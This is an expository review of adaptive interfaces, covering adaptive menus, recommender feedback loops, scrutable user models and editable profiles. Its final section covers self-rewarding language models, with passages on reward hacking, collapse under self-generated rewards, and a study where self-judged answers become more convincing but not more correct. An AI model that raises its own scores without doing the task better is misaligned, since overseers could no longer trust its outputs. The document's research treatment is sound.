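Sears and Shneiderman suggest that people go straight to familiar items but scan down the menu for unfamiliar ones. On their figures, moving a familiar item from twelfth place to second would cut its selection time from about 1.66 seconds to 1.15, once the user had learned its new place. If the item moved so often that the user always had to scan for it, selecting it in second place would still take about 1.42 seconds. The user would lose more than half of the saving, not counting any time spent looking in the old place. These estimates extrapolate from menus whose items did not move, and Sears and Shneiderman found no statistical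 evidence that their pair of formulas fitted better than simpler alternatives.

They also tried split menus in two workplaces. Their software recorded which fonts people chose in MacWrite and Microsoft Word for four weeks, then rearranged each font menu once and left it unchanged for another five. Six people shared four computers at the University of Maryland, and eleven people at NASA each had their own. Average selection times fell by 17% at NASA, and by 27% and 58% for the two programs at Maryland. Of the 13 people who gave an opinion, nine preferred the split menus, one preferred the old ones and three had no preference.

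No group kept the old menus during the later weeks, so the study has the same before-and-after problem as the error-counting database. The largest comparable saving in the controlled experiment was about 14%. The workplace saving may have been larger because some menus were longer and two or three fonts made up 70–90% of selections, compared with 60% for the popular items in the laboratory. Still, both studies found savings.

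The benefit disappeared when menus changed more often. In Findlater and McGrenere's 2004 experiment, people were slower with a split menu whose top section could change after every selection than with one that stayed fixed. Findlater and Gajos read the two sets of results together as evidence that the frequency of change matters. They were comparing different studies, but the menus had the same basic design.

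None of these menu experiments measured hunting in the full sense, where a user and a menu keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. The researchers mostly told people what to select, so people could change how they looked for an item but not which item they wanted. The experiments do show that moving menu items can prevent people from benefiting from what they have learned.

### When the interface confirms its own guesses

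An adaptive interface can also reinforce its own early guesses, even if it never swings back and forth. If it shows the items people have used before, they may choose those items again because they are shown, and the interface's guesses will then seem correct.

The menus in Microsoft Office 2000 could reinforce their own earlier choices. As Findlater and McGrenere describe them, they opened in a short form that left out many items. To see the rest, the user had to wait a few seconds or click an arrow. Anything the user chose from the long menu was added to the short one, and items that went unused for a while were dropped. If two commands would do a job equally well but only one was in the short menu, the user might pick that one because it was there, and that choice would help keep it there.

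Recommender systems, which choose films or articles to show people, have a similar structure. Suppose a recommender has two items that a user likes equally, and has recorded one click on each. It shows one item at a time, with a probability equal to that item's share of all clicks so far, and the user clicks whatever appears. This is Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory. Each item's share of the clicks eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is an even chance that one item ends up with more than three quarters of the clicks. The recommender looks perfectly accurate because the user clicks on everything it shows, but its records suggest a strong preference that the user never had.

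Showing some items at random helps, but only slowly if the system treats all clicks alike. Suppose one recommendation in ten is a coin toss between the two items. Their shares will eventually approach one half each, but on average the imbalance after n clicks shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many clicks. The system would learn much faster if it based its estimate only on clicks that followed a coin toss. Waggoner's random changes to a decoder likewise produce some evidence that the loop's history has not shaped. A language model can lose variety in a related way, known as model collapse, when it trains on text that it or other models wrote.

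People usually have more freedom than the user in this example. They can search for an item, open the long menu or refuse a recommendation. How strongly an interface confirms its own predictions depends on how much effort these alternatives take and whether people know about them.

Adaptive menus that predict accurately can leave people less aware of the functions they have not used. Findlater and Gajos add that people were slower with less accurate menus but knew more of the functions. This is why Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, argued that the usual performance measures were not enough to evaluate interfaces that hide functions.

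These results show that a menu that predicts well narrows what people notice, which is only one part of the self-confirming loop. People choosing freely could plausibly then select from this narrower set and make the menu's predictions look even better. The experiment did not test this, because Findlater and McGrenere used a fixed sequence of selections that the menus could not influence.

Findlater and Gajos suggest that lower awareness is more harmful in complex software whose users are supposed to become experts, such as programming tools. For a program that people open occasionally to do the same few things, speed on those things may matter more than awareness.

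### Slower, later or smaller changes

The simplest remedy for instability is to change the interface less often, though how much less depends on the system. In *Looking Back to the Future*, MacKenzie (2026) notes that feedback loops in adaptive systems can last from less than a second to months or years. MacKenzie compares them by extending the psychologist Allen Newell's scale of human action, in which each band is ten times as long as the one below. Recalibrating a decoder every twenty seconds falls near the ten-second band, while Sears and Shneiderman's four weeks of recording fall in the band for weeks.

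MacKenzie asks researchers to report how far back a system looks and how long a period of events it uses. Reporting how often the interface changes would also help, because an interface that uses a long history can still change quickly. The adaptive menu in the 2004 experiment, for example, kept a running count of every selection but could rearrange its top section after each one.

When an interface changes slowly, the user does more of the adapting. In the two-learner model, if the system waits ten steps before moving, a user with a rate of 0.2 will already have closed 89% of the gap alone. A slow system also falls behind when the user's needs change. A font menu based on last month's documents is not much use for a new project with a different house style. If several people share one slow-changing menu, as they did at Maryland, it may suit their average habits without suiting any of them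 well. Sears and Shneiderman recommended separate menus, or ordinary ones, where people's habits differed greatly.

Adapting once at the start avoids some of these problems if the relevant facts about the user are unlikely to change soon. Findlater and Gajos describe SUPPLE, a system that detects people's motor abilities and generates an interface to suit them. In a study with 17 participants, people with motor impairments were faster and more accurate with their personalised interface than with the manufacturer's default, and strongly preferred it. Able-bodied participants also got faster, but by less, and they preferred the look of the default. Even a one-off change takes away an interface people know, so the benefit has to be large enough to make up for that.

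A system can also wait for natural breaks in the interaction before it adapts, as Benyon and Murray advise. *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026) proposes a system that does this for people who need help with speech and language. At first, the system would change how it presents information only between messages, never while someone is reading a sentence. It would keep long-term preferences in a slowly updated profile, separate from its record of recent performance. Users and clinicians could override its choices.

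Waiting for a break has its own drawbacks. The program has to recognise when a task has ended, and a pause in typing might mean the user is thinking. Someone who is struggling gets no help until the task is over. A break makes the change less disruptive, but the user still has to learn what changed.

To preserve that memory, designers can confine the changes to a fixed area, such as the top of a menu or a separate toolbar. The program can either move items into this area or copy them there. Moving an item takes it away from the place where the user learned to find it and may shift the items around it, while copying leaves the original where it was. Findlater and Gajos call the copying design elective, because the user can ignore the adaptive area and use the original item instead. In experiments, people were faster with the copying design than with the one that moved items, and they preferred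 it.

Copying takes up space, and people have to check whether the program has copied anything useful. In the Windows XP Start menu, the user has to glance at the suggested programs before deciding whether to open the full list. People may not check the adaptive area if it is far from where they normally look, as it was in the toolbar experiment. Small screens have less room for copies, but Findlater and Gajos report that adaptive split menus helped people more on a handheld-sized screen than on a desktop one, because navigating the small screen was harder.

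Some designs leave every item in place and change only how it looks. Highlighting in colour the items a program predicts the user will want has not made people faster than they are with an ordinary menu. A technique called ephemeral adaptation has worked better. When the menu opens, the predicted items appear at once and the others fade in gradually. This draws attention to the predicted items, but when the prediction is wrong, the user may have to wait for the right item to become visible.

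An adaptive interface can reinforce its own predictions even when its layout is stable. A copied item is still easier to reach, so people may choose it more often, and the program may then treat those choices as evidence that the prediction was right. Keeping the original in view makes the alternatives easier to find but doesn't remove this bias. Findlater and Gajos suggest that an adaptive interface could also predict functions that are new to the user but potentially useful. Each one would take the place of something the user was more likely to want, so the interface would be slightly less efficient in the short term in exchange for information about what else the user might need.

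## Could users understand and steer an interface that changed itself?

A user who suspects that an adaptive menu has learned the wrong thing may have no way to check. Microsoft Office 2000 recorded which menu items each person used, but Findlater and McGrenere point out that people could not view or edit this record. To correct one bad guess, they had to turn the adaptive menus off or erase the whole record and start again.

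### Scrutable user models

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that users should be able to find out what a system has concluded about them, why, and how to change those conclusions. She called this scrutability. Her paper *Learner Control* describes a scrutable learner model as one that lets learners see both the model and the processes behind its conclusions. Many tutoring programs of the time had a "skillometer", which showed the learner's progress on each skill but gave only limited access to the model behind it.

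*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives the example of Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper. Its user model includes a preference for films about Flipper, the dolphin, and Jane might wonder where that came from. Perhaps she gave high ratings to several children's films about animals, or ordered some from an online service that shares its data with the newspaper.

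The newspaper can answer Jane only if it has kept this evidence. Kay's group developed the accretion representation for this purpose. The user model accumulates evidence and its sources, and the system interprets the evidence to reach a conclusion. The system can then show the user both the evidence and the interpretation.

Suppose the newspaper has recorded Jane's ratings, her orders and a later statement that she is tired of dolphins. One program might give the most weight to what Jane says, and another to what she buys. Their conclusions would differ, but each program could show her how it reached them. If the orders were presents for a nephew, Jane could ask the newspaper to ignore them. If the newspaper had stored only a score for Flipper films, she could lower the score, but her next present would raise it again. A self-training loop that keeps its latest weights but not its old training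 data has a similar problem, because users can't inspect or exclude the data that shaped it.

*Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour* (Cheverst, Byun and colleagues, 2005) describes a later version called accretion-resolution, which also represents sensors and rates their reliability so that a system can decide what to conclude when two sensors disagree about where someone is.

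Kay had several reasons for opening up the user model. Users can correct its mistakes, and programmers may take more care if they know users will look at it. Kay also thought it might help with hunting, because users who can see what the system is trying to do don't have to guess from its changing behaviour. Another reason was legal, as a 1995 European directive gave people a right to see their personal data in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source.

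Users may be able to inspect a large user model and still find it hard to understand. Kay wanted them to have an overview, a more detailed view and explanations of unfamiliar terms. For example, a child learning subtraction may not know that a "minuend" is the number being subtracted from, and so cannot judge whether the model correctly records how well they understand minuends. Kay also suggested what-if experiments, in which learners change the model, see how the teaching changes, and then undo the edit.

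In the mid-1990s, Kristina Höök and her colleagues in Sweden developed a "glass box" approach that deals with the vocabulary problem at the design stage. They wanted users of POP, their adaptive help system made of linked pages, to be able to inspect how it adapted and control the results, so they tied the adaptation to concepts that users already knew from their work. A glass-box version of Benyon and Murray's university database might display a message that it had switched to menus because two of the last twelve lookups failed. Users would find a message about their low spatial ability harder to check and more insulting.

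The two approaches can work together, since accretion preserves the evidence and the glass box puts it in familiar terms. Both are easier when the program's reasoning is simple enough to explain. Cheverst and colleagues built an office system that used readings such as temperature, noise and light to learn when people turned on their fans and heaters. It used decision trees, which produce IF-THEN rules that people can read and override. One version also gave a confidence level for each rule. By contrast, the Adaptive House in Colorado used a neural network and more than 75 sensors to control a home, and its occupants could not inspect its reasoning or explicitly influence it.

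### Finding the explanation and acting on it

Even a good explanation doesn't help people who never find it, and some who find it may still not know what to do next. Tutor, a web-based teaching system at the University of Sydney, provides evidence on both points. Students answered questions about their goals and interests, and Tutor added or removed parts of each lesson to suit their answers.

*How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes a field trial in which 113 students registered. Of these, 29% explored the adaptivity, and 27% of those who did checked what Tutor had included and where it had left something out. That is about nine people, or 8% of those who registered. The others may have been happy with their lessons, so this doesn't show that the explanations were bad. But a designer who relies on users to catch mistakes should expect that most users won't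 check.

The first Tutor showed where it had left material out but not what the material was. Some students also did not realise they could change their answers later. In an evaluation of the second version, users could not scrutinise the adaptation effectively, so the researchers completely redesigned the explanations for Tutor3. A link at the bottom of each adapted page was labelled "How was this page adapted to you?" It led to a list of the answers that had affected the page, and from there to a copy of the lesson with added text in green and omitted text in red.

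Five people tested Tutor3 by playing Fred, a fictitious student who wanted to learn Unix. Their worksheet tasks were to find out what Tutor3 had changed for Fred, predict what a different answer would do, and then change it.

| Participant | Finding the explanation | Understanding it | Changing the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needed help | Partly | Could not find the profile |
| 2 | Needed help | Yes | Yes |
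| 3 | Needed help | Only late in the test | Yes |
| 4 | Found it alone | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | A browser fault opened it | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the four people who had to look for the explanation found it unaided, even though the worksheet had told them there was something to find. Understanding the explanation was easier than finding it, but acting on it was a separate problem. Participant 1 understood much of it but could not work out how to reach the profile.

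All five participants understood that Fred's answers determined the adaptation, but three were unsure at first whether or how he could change it later, even though a message at the top of the page they had just filled in said that he could. Participant 3 came up with another method, changing an answer and returning to the lesson to look for differences. This revealed what Tutor3 had added but not what it had left out. Users can question something odd on the screen, but they are unlikely to notice that a paragraph is missing if they have never seen it.

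The study had only five participants, so it can reveal problems but not how common they are. The researchers suggested a short tutorial, but admitted that it would help only students who did it. Tutor3 was also an easy case, because its user model contained only the user's own answers. People would probably find it harder to scrutinise a model inferred from months of behaviour.

### Accuracy or predictability?

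Users can manage without an explanation if they can predict what an interface will do. But a simple rule that people can follow may make less accurate guesses than a complex program. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) tested how much each of the two qualities matters.

Twenty-three volunteers used a modified version of Microsoft Word with an extra toolbar that held copies of eight buttons. The screen showed a picture of a button, and the participant had to click that button either on the extra toolbar or in its usual place in a menu. The extra toolbar was far enough away that people had to look across the screen to check it. The toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time.

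In the predictable conditions, the toolbar always held the eight most recently used buttons, while in the others its contents changed at random. The researchers used the random toolbar as an unrealistic, extreme case of a program that users cannot understand. They fixed the contents in advance to get the accuracy they wanted. Each participant made 60 clicks in each of the four conditions and rated each toolbar from 1 to 7.

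| Toolbar | Task time (seconds) | Use when it had the right button | "In control" rating | "Knew when it would help" rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 | 69% | 3.19 | 1.95 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 | 89% | 4.27 | 2.64 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 | 73% | 4.41 | 3.24 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 | 84% | 5.05 | 4.24 |

When the toolbar was more accurate, people worked faster, were more likely to use it when it could help, and found it more useful and less frustrating. Predictability had no significant effect on speed or use, which surprised the researchers. Accuracy and predictability made people feel more in control by similar amounts.

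Gajos and colleagues compared the accurate random toolbar with the less accurate predictable one. The random toolbar was faster, and people rated it more useful, less frustrating and better for their efficiency, but they still found it less predictable. Accuracy could not fully make up for unpredictability because the two affected different parts of people's experience.

This makes sense, because accuracy determines how often the toolbar has the right button, while predictability helps people know when it does. Participants judged accuracy very well, with average estimates of 50% and 69%. But someone who knows that a random toolbar is right 70% of the time still doesn't know whether it will be right next time. If they always check it, three checks in ten will be wasted. With the predictable toolbar, they can skip it when they know they haven't recently used the button they need.

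Eye-tracking data from 16 participants fit this explanation, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. People looked at the toolbar and failed to find the button 41% of the time when the toolbar was random and 34% of the time when it was predictable. If they had always checked the toolbar, they would have failed to find the button there 40% of the time, averaged over the two levels of accuracy.

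A more accurate toolbar made people feel more in control, even though nobody in the experiment could change how it worked. Asking users whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to find out whether they could correct the system if it went wrong.

### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated how much control users should give up. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and immediately see the effects of quick, reversible actions. Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act on the user's behalf. *Interactions* magazine published excerpts from the debate as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

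Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He thought people could take responsibility for what they did with a computer only if they understood it and could predict the results. He gave the example of control rooms and cockpits, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do in an emergency tend to switch it off, even if it could help.

Shneiderman also thought designers underestimated what people could do with a good display. His group had plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders on a single chart. When unexpected lines appeared, the researchers suspected a bug, but the lines turned out to be groups of young people arrested for drug possession on the same day in the same county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person might notice at a glance.

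Maes replied that computers and their users had changed. Twenty years earlier, nothing on a computer moved unless the user moved it. The web was vast, disorganised and constantly changing. Many of its users had no training and too many things to keep track of. She argued that at some point people have to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want a mechanic to do it.

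Users could delegate a task and still keep some control over it. Maes described Kasbah, an electronic marketplace in which a user could tell an agent to sell a CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. The user set the goal and the limits, and the agent handled the individual offers. Maes also limited her argument for delegation to tasks where a mistake, such as recommending a dull web page, would do little harm.

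Both made concessions. Maes said that agents complemented direct manipulation, that users had to be able to bypass them, and that a good agent needed to provide "understanding and control". Shneiderman was delighted with this and said he could have written her slide himself. He accepted that adaptation could be useful below the surface, as long as what the user saw remained predictable. For example, a car engine adjusts to the temperature and fuel mixture, but the driver just presses the pedal and the car goes.

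Shneiderman's distinction works for a car because the pedal has much the same effect whatever adjustments the engine makes. It is harder to apply to a program that recommends news or films, because the program's adjustments change the recommendations the user sees. Maes's mechanic is a good model for delegation when the customer can tell whether the car has been fixed, but less so when the customer cannot tell or never finds out what the mechanic decided not to do.

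An incident at one of the debates illustrates both positions. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague photographed the event with the camera, and almost all the pictures were unusable because it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. He hadn't known that it focused on a small area in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman took this as evidence that people need some knowledge to use agents well, and he accepted part of the blame for not explaining the camera.

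### What control costs the user

Shneiderman ended by asking researchers to stop arguing about which systems were friendlier and to test them on real users. Findlater and McGrenere's 2004 experiment, which found adaptive menus slower than fixed ones, also tested menus that users could customise. The 27 participants made the same 200 selections twice with each type of menu, and could change the customisable one during the break between rounds.

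In the second round, people took an average of 307 seconds with the fixed menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The 22 people who customised their menus to suit the task averaged 301 seconds with the adaptable menu, almost exactly their time with the fixed menu. This is impressive because the researchers had filled the top of the fixed menu with the items they knew people would need most, which a designer would rarely know in advance.

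But the experiment made customising unusually easy. Participants got instructions and time to customise, and had just practised the exact selections they were about to repeat. Even so, three did not customise at all, and two did not seem to understand how. Four of these five had started with the adaptable menu, before seeing one that already had useful items at the top. Findlater and McGrenere concluded that people may need to see an example before they recognise the value of customising.

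Customising took 142 seconds on average. Between the two rounds, the 22 customisers became about 102 seconds faster with the adaptable menu and 22 seconds faster with the fixed one. If the improvement with the fixed menu came from practice, customising saved about 80 seconds per 200 selections, and users would recover the time they spent on it after roughly 360 selections. The researchers took the selections from an office assistant's records, in which 200 covered about four weeks, so 360 would take about seven weeks.

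The adaptive menu needed no such effort, and the customised menu was only 26 seconds faster per round. At that rate, users would need about five months to save as much time as they had spent customising. It would take longer if their needs changed and they had to customise the menu again.

People cared about more than speed, and no single design would have pleased everyone. Fifteen participants liked the adaptable menu best, while eight preferred the adaptive menu and four the fixed one. Sixteen thought the adaptable menu was the most efficient, although it was no faster overall than the fixed one.

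Jameson and Schwarzkopf (2002), in *Pros and Cons of Controllability*, found a similar split over a smaller decision: when a system should update its recommendations. Eighteen people, nearly all students, used a website for a conference on user modelling. They read emails from fictitious researchers and had seven minutes to find suitable events for each researcher. One version of the site updated its recommendations automatically after almost every change to the list, another updated them only when the user clicked a button, and a third had no recommendations.

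People found about the same number of relevant events with all three. When they had to request updates, they did so 30% as often as the automatic version updated itself, but they received 59% as many recommendations because more new ones had built up between updates. On average, they accepted the same number of recommendations in both versions and rejected the same number. They didn't respond to most of the extra automatic recommendations, many of which disappeared at the next update before the user had dealt with them.

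Participants disagreed strongly about which version was better. One wrote that he hated having information appear automatically. He had dealt with all three recommendations from the single update he requested with the button, but followed up only four of the eight he received automatically. Another preferred automatic updates because pressing the button each time took too long. A third forgot about the button and never used the recommendations.

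Automatic adaptation takes up users' attention even when they intend to ignore it. They have more text to look past, the system may respond more slowly, and a useful suggestion may vanish before they read it. Adaptation on request requires users to remember that it is available and make the effort to ask. A setting that lets people choose between the two adds another decision, and Jameson and Schwarzkopf doubted that users would consider all the relevant factors.

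The researchers also considered letting the system estimate whether an update was worth the interruption, with users setting the threshold. This would prevent some unwanted updates, but users would then have to understand the threshold. They concluded that no arrangement would give everyone the right amount of control all the time. The test was short and all the participants were men, so it is weak evidence of which version people would prefer after months of use.

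Asking for permission before each change can be disruptive. Cheverst and colleagues' office system could ask, "Shall I turn on the fan?", and the user could dismiss the question, but someone who is concentrating may find it more annoying than the heat. In the first version, users had to report every time they used the fan or opened a window. They found this too arduous, so the researchers switched to sensors. A model home called House_n turned on a tiny light at a window when it was a good time to open it. The person could ignore the light and still decided whether to open the window.

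Sometimes automatic adaptation gives the user more control overall. Jameson and Schwarzkopf mention people with physical impairments who cannot use a keyboard until its settings have changed, and so could not request the change by typing.

### Profiles written in plain language

Language models have made it practical to store a user model as ordinary text. A program can summarise someone's viewing history as a sentence or a list of interests, which the user can read and edit. This removes much of Kay's vocabulary problem. But the text may not describe everything the system uses, and editing it may not have the intended effect.

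Meta has deployed such profiles on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes interests based on a person's recent activity. The system then searches the person's history for posts or videos that support each interest and, in the chosen configuration, drops any interest with fewer than three. Like Kay's representation, it links each conclusion to its evidence. It stores the user's additions and removals separately and gives them priority, so later inferences cannot quietly reverse them.

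When 393 people reviewed their profiles, they rated about 88.5% of the interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being personally interested, and another 29% reflected passing interests. The viewing history did contain evidence for these interests, so only the user could reliably have corrected them.

The profile shows users a selection from a larger set of interests, and the recommender has other internal information it does not show. In a separate test, the system could match only 54% of the items in people's histories to any interest it had kept. A user could approve every line of the profile and still get recommendations based on something else.

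Users who watched more than ten videos after adding interests received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of those interests, on average. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, so Meta measured the difference by randomly assigning users to versions with more or fewer of the components built to make the recommender act on profile edits. The full set raised same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points compared with none. Finding extra videos on the topic contributed most, followed by reserving places near the top of the feed and boosting the videos' rankings.

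It is less clear whether people got what they wanted. They liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their added interests, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they also skipped more of the matching videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. These comparisons were not randomised. The results might mean that the matches were poor, or that people ask for things they think they should watch.

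Removing an interest is a different problem because the system has to recognise related videos wherever they come from. Adding a step that demoted similar content reduced the same-day reappearance of unwanted interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter alone.

Without this kind of machinery, an editable profile can be almost useless. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested an earlier research system that predicts film ratings from a written profile. They edited a profile to favor crime and mystery thrillers instead of romantic comedies, then compared the predictions for 330 romance, action and crime titles before and after the edit. The average predicted rating rose by 0.07, with no significant difference between genres. Crime titles' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

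A simple formula shows what went wrong. The predicted rating of item i for a user with profile p is roughly

rating = aᵢ + bₚ + cₚᵢ

where a depends only on the item, b only on the profile, and c on how well the two match. Raising b gives every title a higher rating and leaves their order unchanged. Only c can move crime titles above romances. In Mamie and van den Bergh's tests, the profile's general effect accounted for about 48% of the variation in predicted ratings. The matching part accounted for 16% when the model saw descriptions of the items, and for just 4% when it saw only titles.

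The wording of the edit did not cause the failure. The researchers also altered the model's internal representation of the user directly, until a test that read genre preference from it went from 6% to 100% in favour of crime. The average rank of crime titles still moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330. Anyone who inspected the profile, or even the model's internal representation of it, would have thought the edit had worked.

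Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the failure to training the model to predict how people rated things they had already chosen, rather than what they would choose. They tested this by hiding one item each user had liked among 99 others. A standard method trained to rank items placed the liked item at the 81st percentile on average. A closely related method trained to predict ratings placed it at the 55th, and the profile-based system placed it at the 51st to 54th, where chance is the 50th. So the fix may be to train the recommender for a different goal and keep the profile as it is.

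Other systems respond to edits but can misinterpret them. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) simulated requests for more or less of 94 kinds of film content, from mysteries to films in which a dog dies. They measured the chance that a film with that content would rank above one without it. When a language model scored the films, asking for more raised this chance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7.

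A faster method compared the profile with film descriptions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. With this method, asking for less of something made it 4.7 points more likely to rank higher. A profile that says "does not want to see mystery movies" is still about mystery movies, so it resembles their descriptions. A user who edited their profile to avoid a distressing subject could see more of it.

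The language model also had more trouble following unusual requests. The requests were clear enough, but the model often lacked information about whether a film contained the thing in question. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies, for example, had almost no effect. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing information to the film descriptions, the average effect of asking for less of something grew from 2.7 to 16.8 points.

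Checking the profile itself cannot reveal these failures. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) had two language models judge edits to colour and product preferences in clothing profiles, and they found that the rest of the profile stayed intact at least 98% of the time. This check is useful because a request for blue clothes should not change someone's taste in shoes, but it tests only the text. People's opinion of a profile can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a music study in which how well a profile seemed to represent someone correlated only weakly with how well the recommendations performed.

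Some designs let users see what a profile does as well as what it contains. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) presents MyScholarQA, a research assistant whose users can edit its conclusions about them and the actions it plans to take as a result. MyScholarQA then highlights the personalised parts of its report, much as Tutor3 marked its changes in green. With Kay's what-if experiments, a recommender could also show the old and new lists side by side before the user saved an edit. This would have exposed both the romance-to-crime failure and the extra mysteries.

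People still have to find these controls. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), people who used chatbots that remember past conversations complained that they could not see how memories were created or edit them properly. They had particular trouble with things the chatbot had inferred about them. Some did not know that tools for managing memories existed.

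Users also have to decide how much detail to manage. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that learns how its users like to be asked questions while they work. Three participants saw their profiles and broadly agreed with them, and all three preferred six general sliders to a checklist of individual techniques. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, however, the most effective edit was a complete rewrite of the profile, which would also take a user the most work. A language model did the rewriting, so the simulations do not show how many people would make the effort.

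## What happens when a language model scores its own answers?

A self-rewarding language model learns from the scores it gives its own answers, so a mistake in its judging can shape the next round of training. An adaptive interface gets outside evidence when a user edits a profile, but the language model has no such user.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding in January 2024 to address two limits of RLHF: people can compare only so many answers, and a frozen reward model cannot get better at judging while the language model improves. The team hoped that a single model that both wrote and judged answers would improve at both. They first fine-tuned a base model on example answers and examples of how to score them, which produced M₁. M₁ then wrote and scored answers to new prompts, and the team used DPO to train it on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring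 answers, which produced M₂. M₂ then wrote and scored the answers for the next round of training.

The first pass used 3,964 pairs. The second used 6,942 and produced the final model, M₃. The rejected answers mattered, since adding only good answers to the training data did not help.

| | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
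| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Maths, code and reasoning score (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Score on other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Accuracy on grade-school maths problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

GPT-4 picked the winners in the first row and gave the scores out of ten. M₃'s answers were 2.3 times as long as M₁'s. Judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, so length may explain some of the gain, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, people also increasingly preferred the later models to a baseline. But these people were the researchers themselves, and length may have influenced them too.

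The initial fine-tuning on scoring examples raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three points. A model had written the scoring examples, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose rankings matched people's. Most of the improvement in judging therefore came from human rankings.

The gains in mathematics were small or absent. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the loop mainly helped the model use what it already knew, though their prompts also included little mathematics. A successor, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), has the model judge each step of a mathematical solution separately. Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds, counting the initial fine-tuning, and left open whether the loop could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

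### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* argues mathematically that such loops are stable. The reward it analyses is the log-probability of an answer under the current model, which is simpler than a written mark out of five. Each update maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the current model. In the ideal case, the update raises every answer's probability to a power greater than one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

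Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, and the power is two. After one round, the first answer's probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. After two rounds it is 0.84, and after three it is 0.96. The calculation is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong.

The paper proves that, after T rounds with n examples each, the final model will usually be confident in its own most likely answer. The share of prompts on which that answer's probability is 1 − δ or less is at most about

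[1 / (γδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the series gives to its favourite answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the favourite and the runner-up. The starting model's uncertainty is measured by κ₀, the average of one divided by the probability of its favourite answer. More examples shrink the whole bound. More rounds shrink the second term in the large brackets exponentially, and the paper takes this to mean that self-rewarding can overcome a poor start.

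The proof assumes that c and γ are above zero, and that the type of model used can represent the ideal updated model. In practice, c may be tiny. A model that is 99% sure of every token gives a 500-token answer a probability of about 0.7%. The definition of c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the second term cannot exceed the first. Adding rounds can therefore cut this bound by half at most, which guarantees much less recovery from a poor start than the exponential term suggests.

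The guarantee also doesn't cover correctness. The paper defines the optimal answer as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that confidently repeats the same mistake satisfies the theorem. The theory also assumes that all answers have the same length, so it cannot explain why the answers in Yuan and colleagues' study grew longer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested rewards based on a model's confidence, or on agreement among its answers, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They found that these rewards strengthened the preferences a model already had, which helped when its confident answers tended to be right. But performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on the training setup. They excluded methods like Yuan and colleagues', in which a model judges its answers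 in writing, from this analysis, so their results don't show that every self-rewarding loop must collapse.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model answered 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, and was rewarded for agreement among its own answers. The model mostly settled on the same letter for every question, so its preferences lost almost all connection with the questions. A large enough bonus for varied choices could prevent this collapse, but it gave the model no information about which letter was right. In one set of tests, every run collapsed with a bonus at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times the threshold.

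### How wrong answers became more convincing

To see whether self-scoring improves answers or only scores, researchers need a check that the training loop never uses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, built one from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the solution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted to ones it had rejected. Separately, a program checked the model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the known solutions, which never appeared in a prompt or affected the training.

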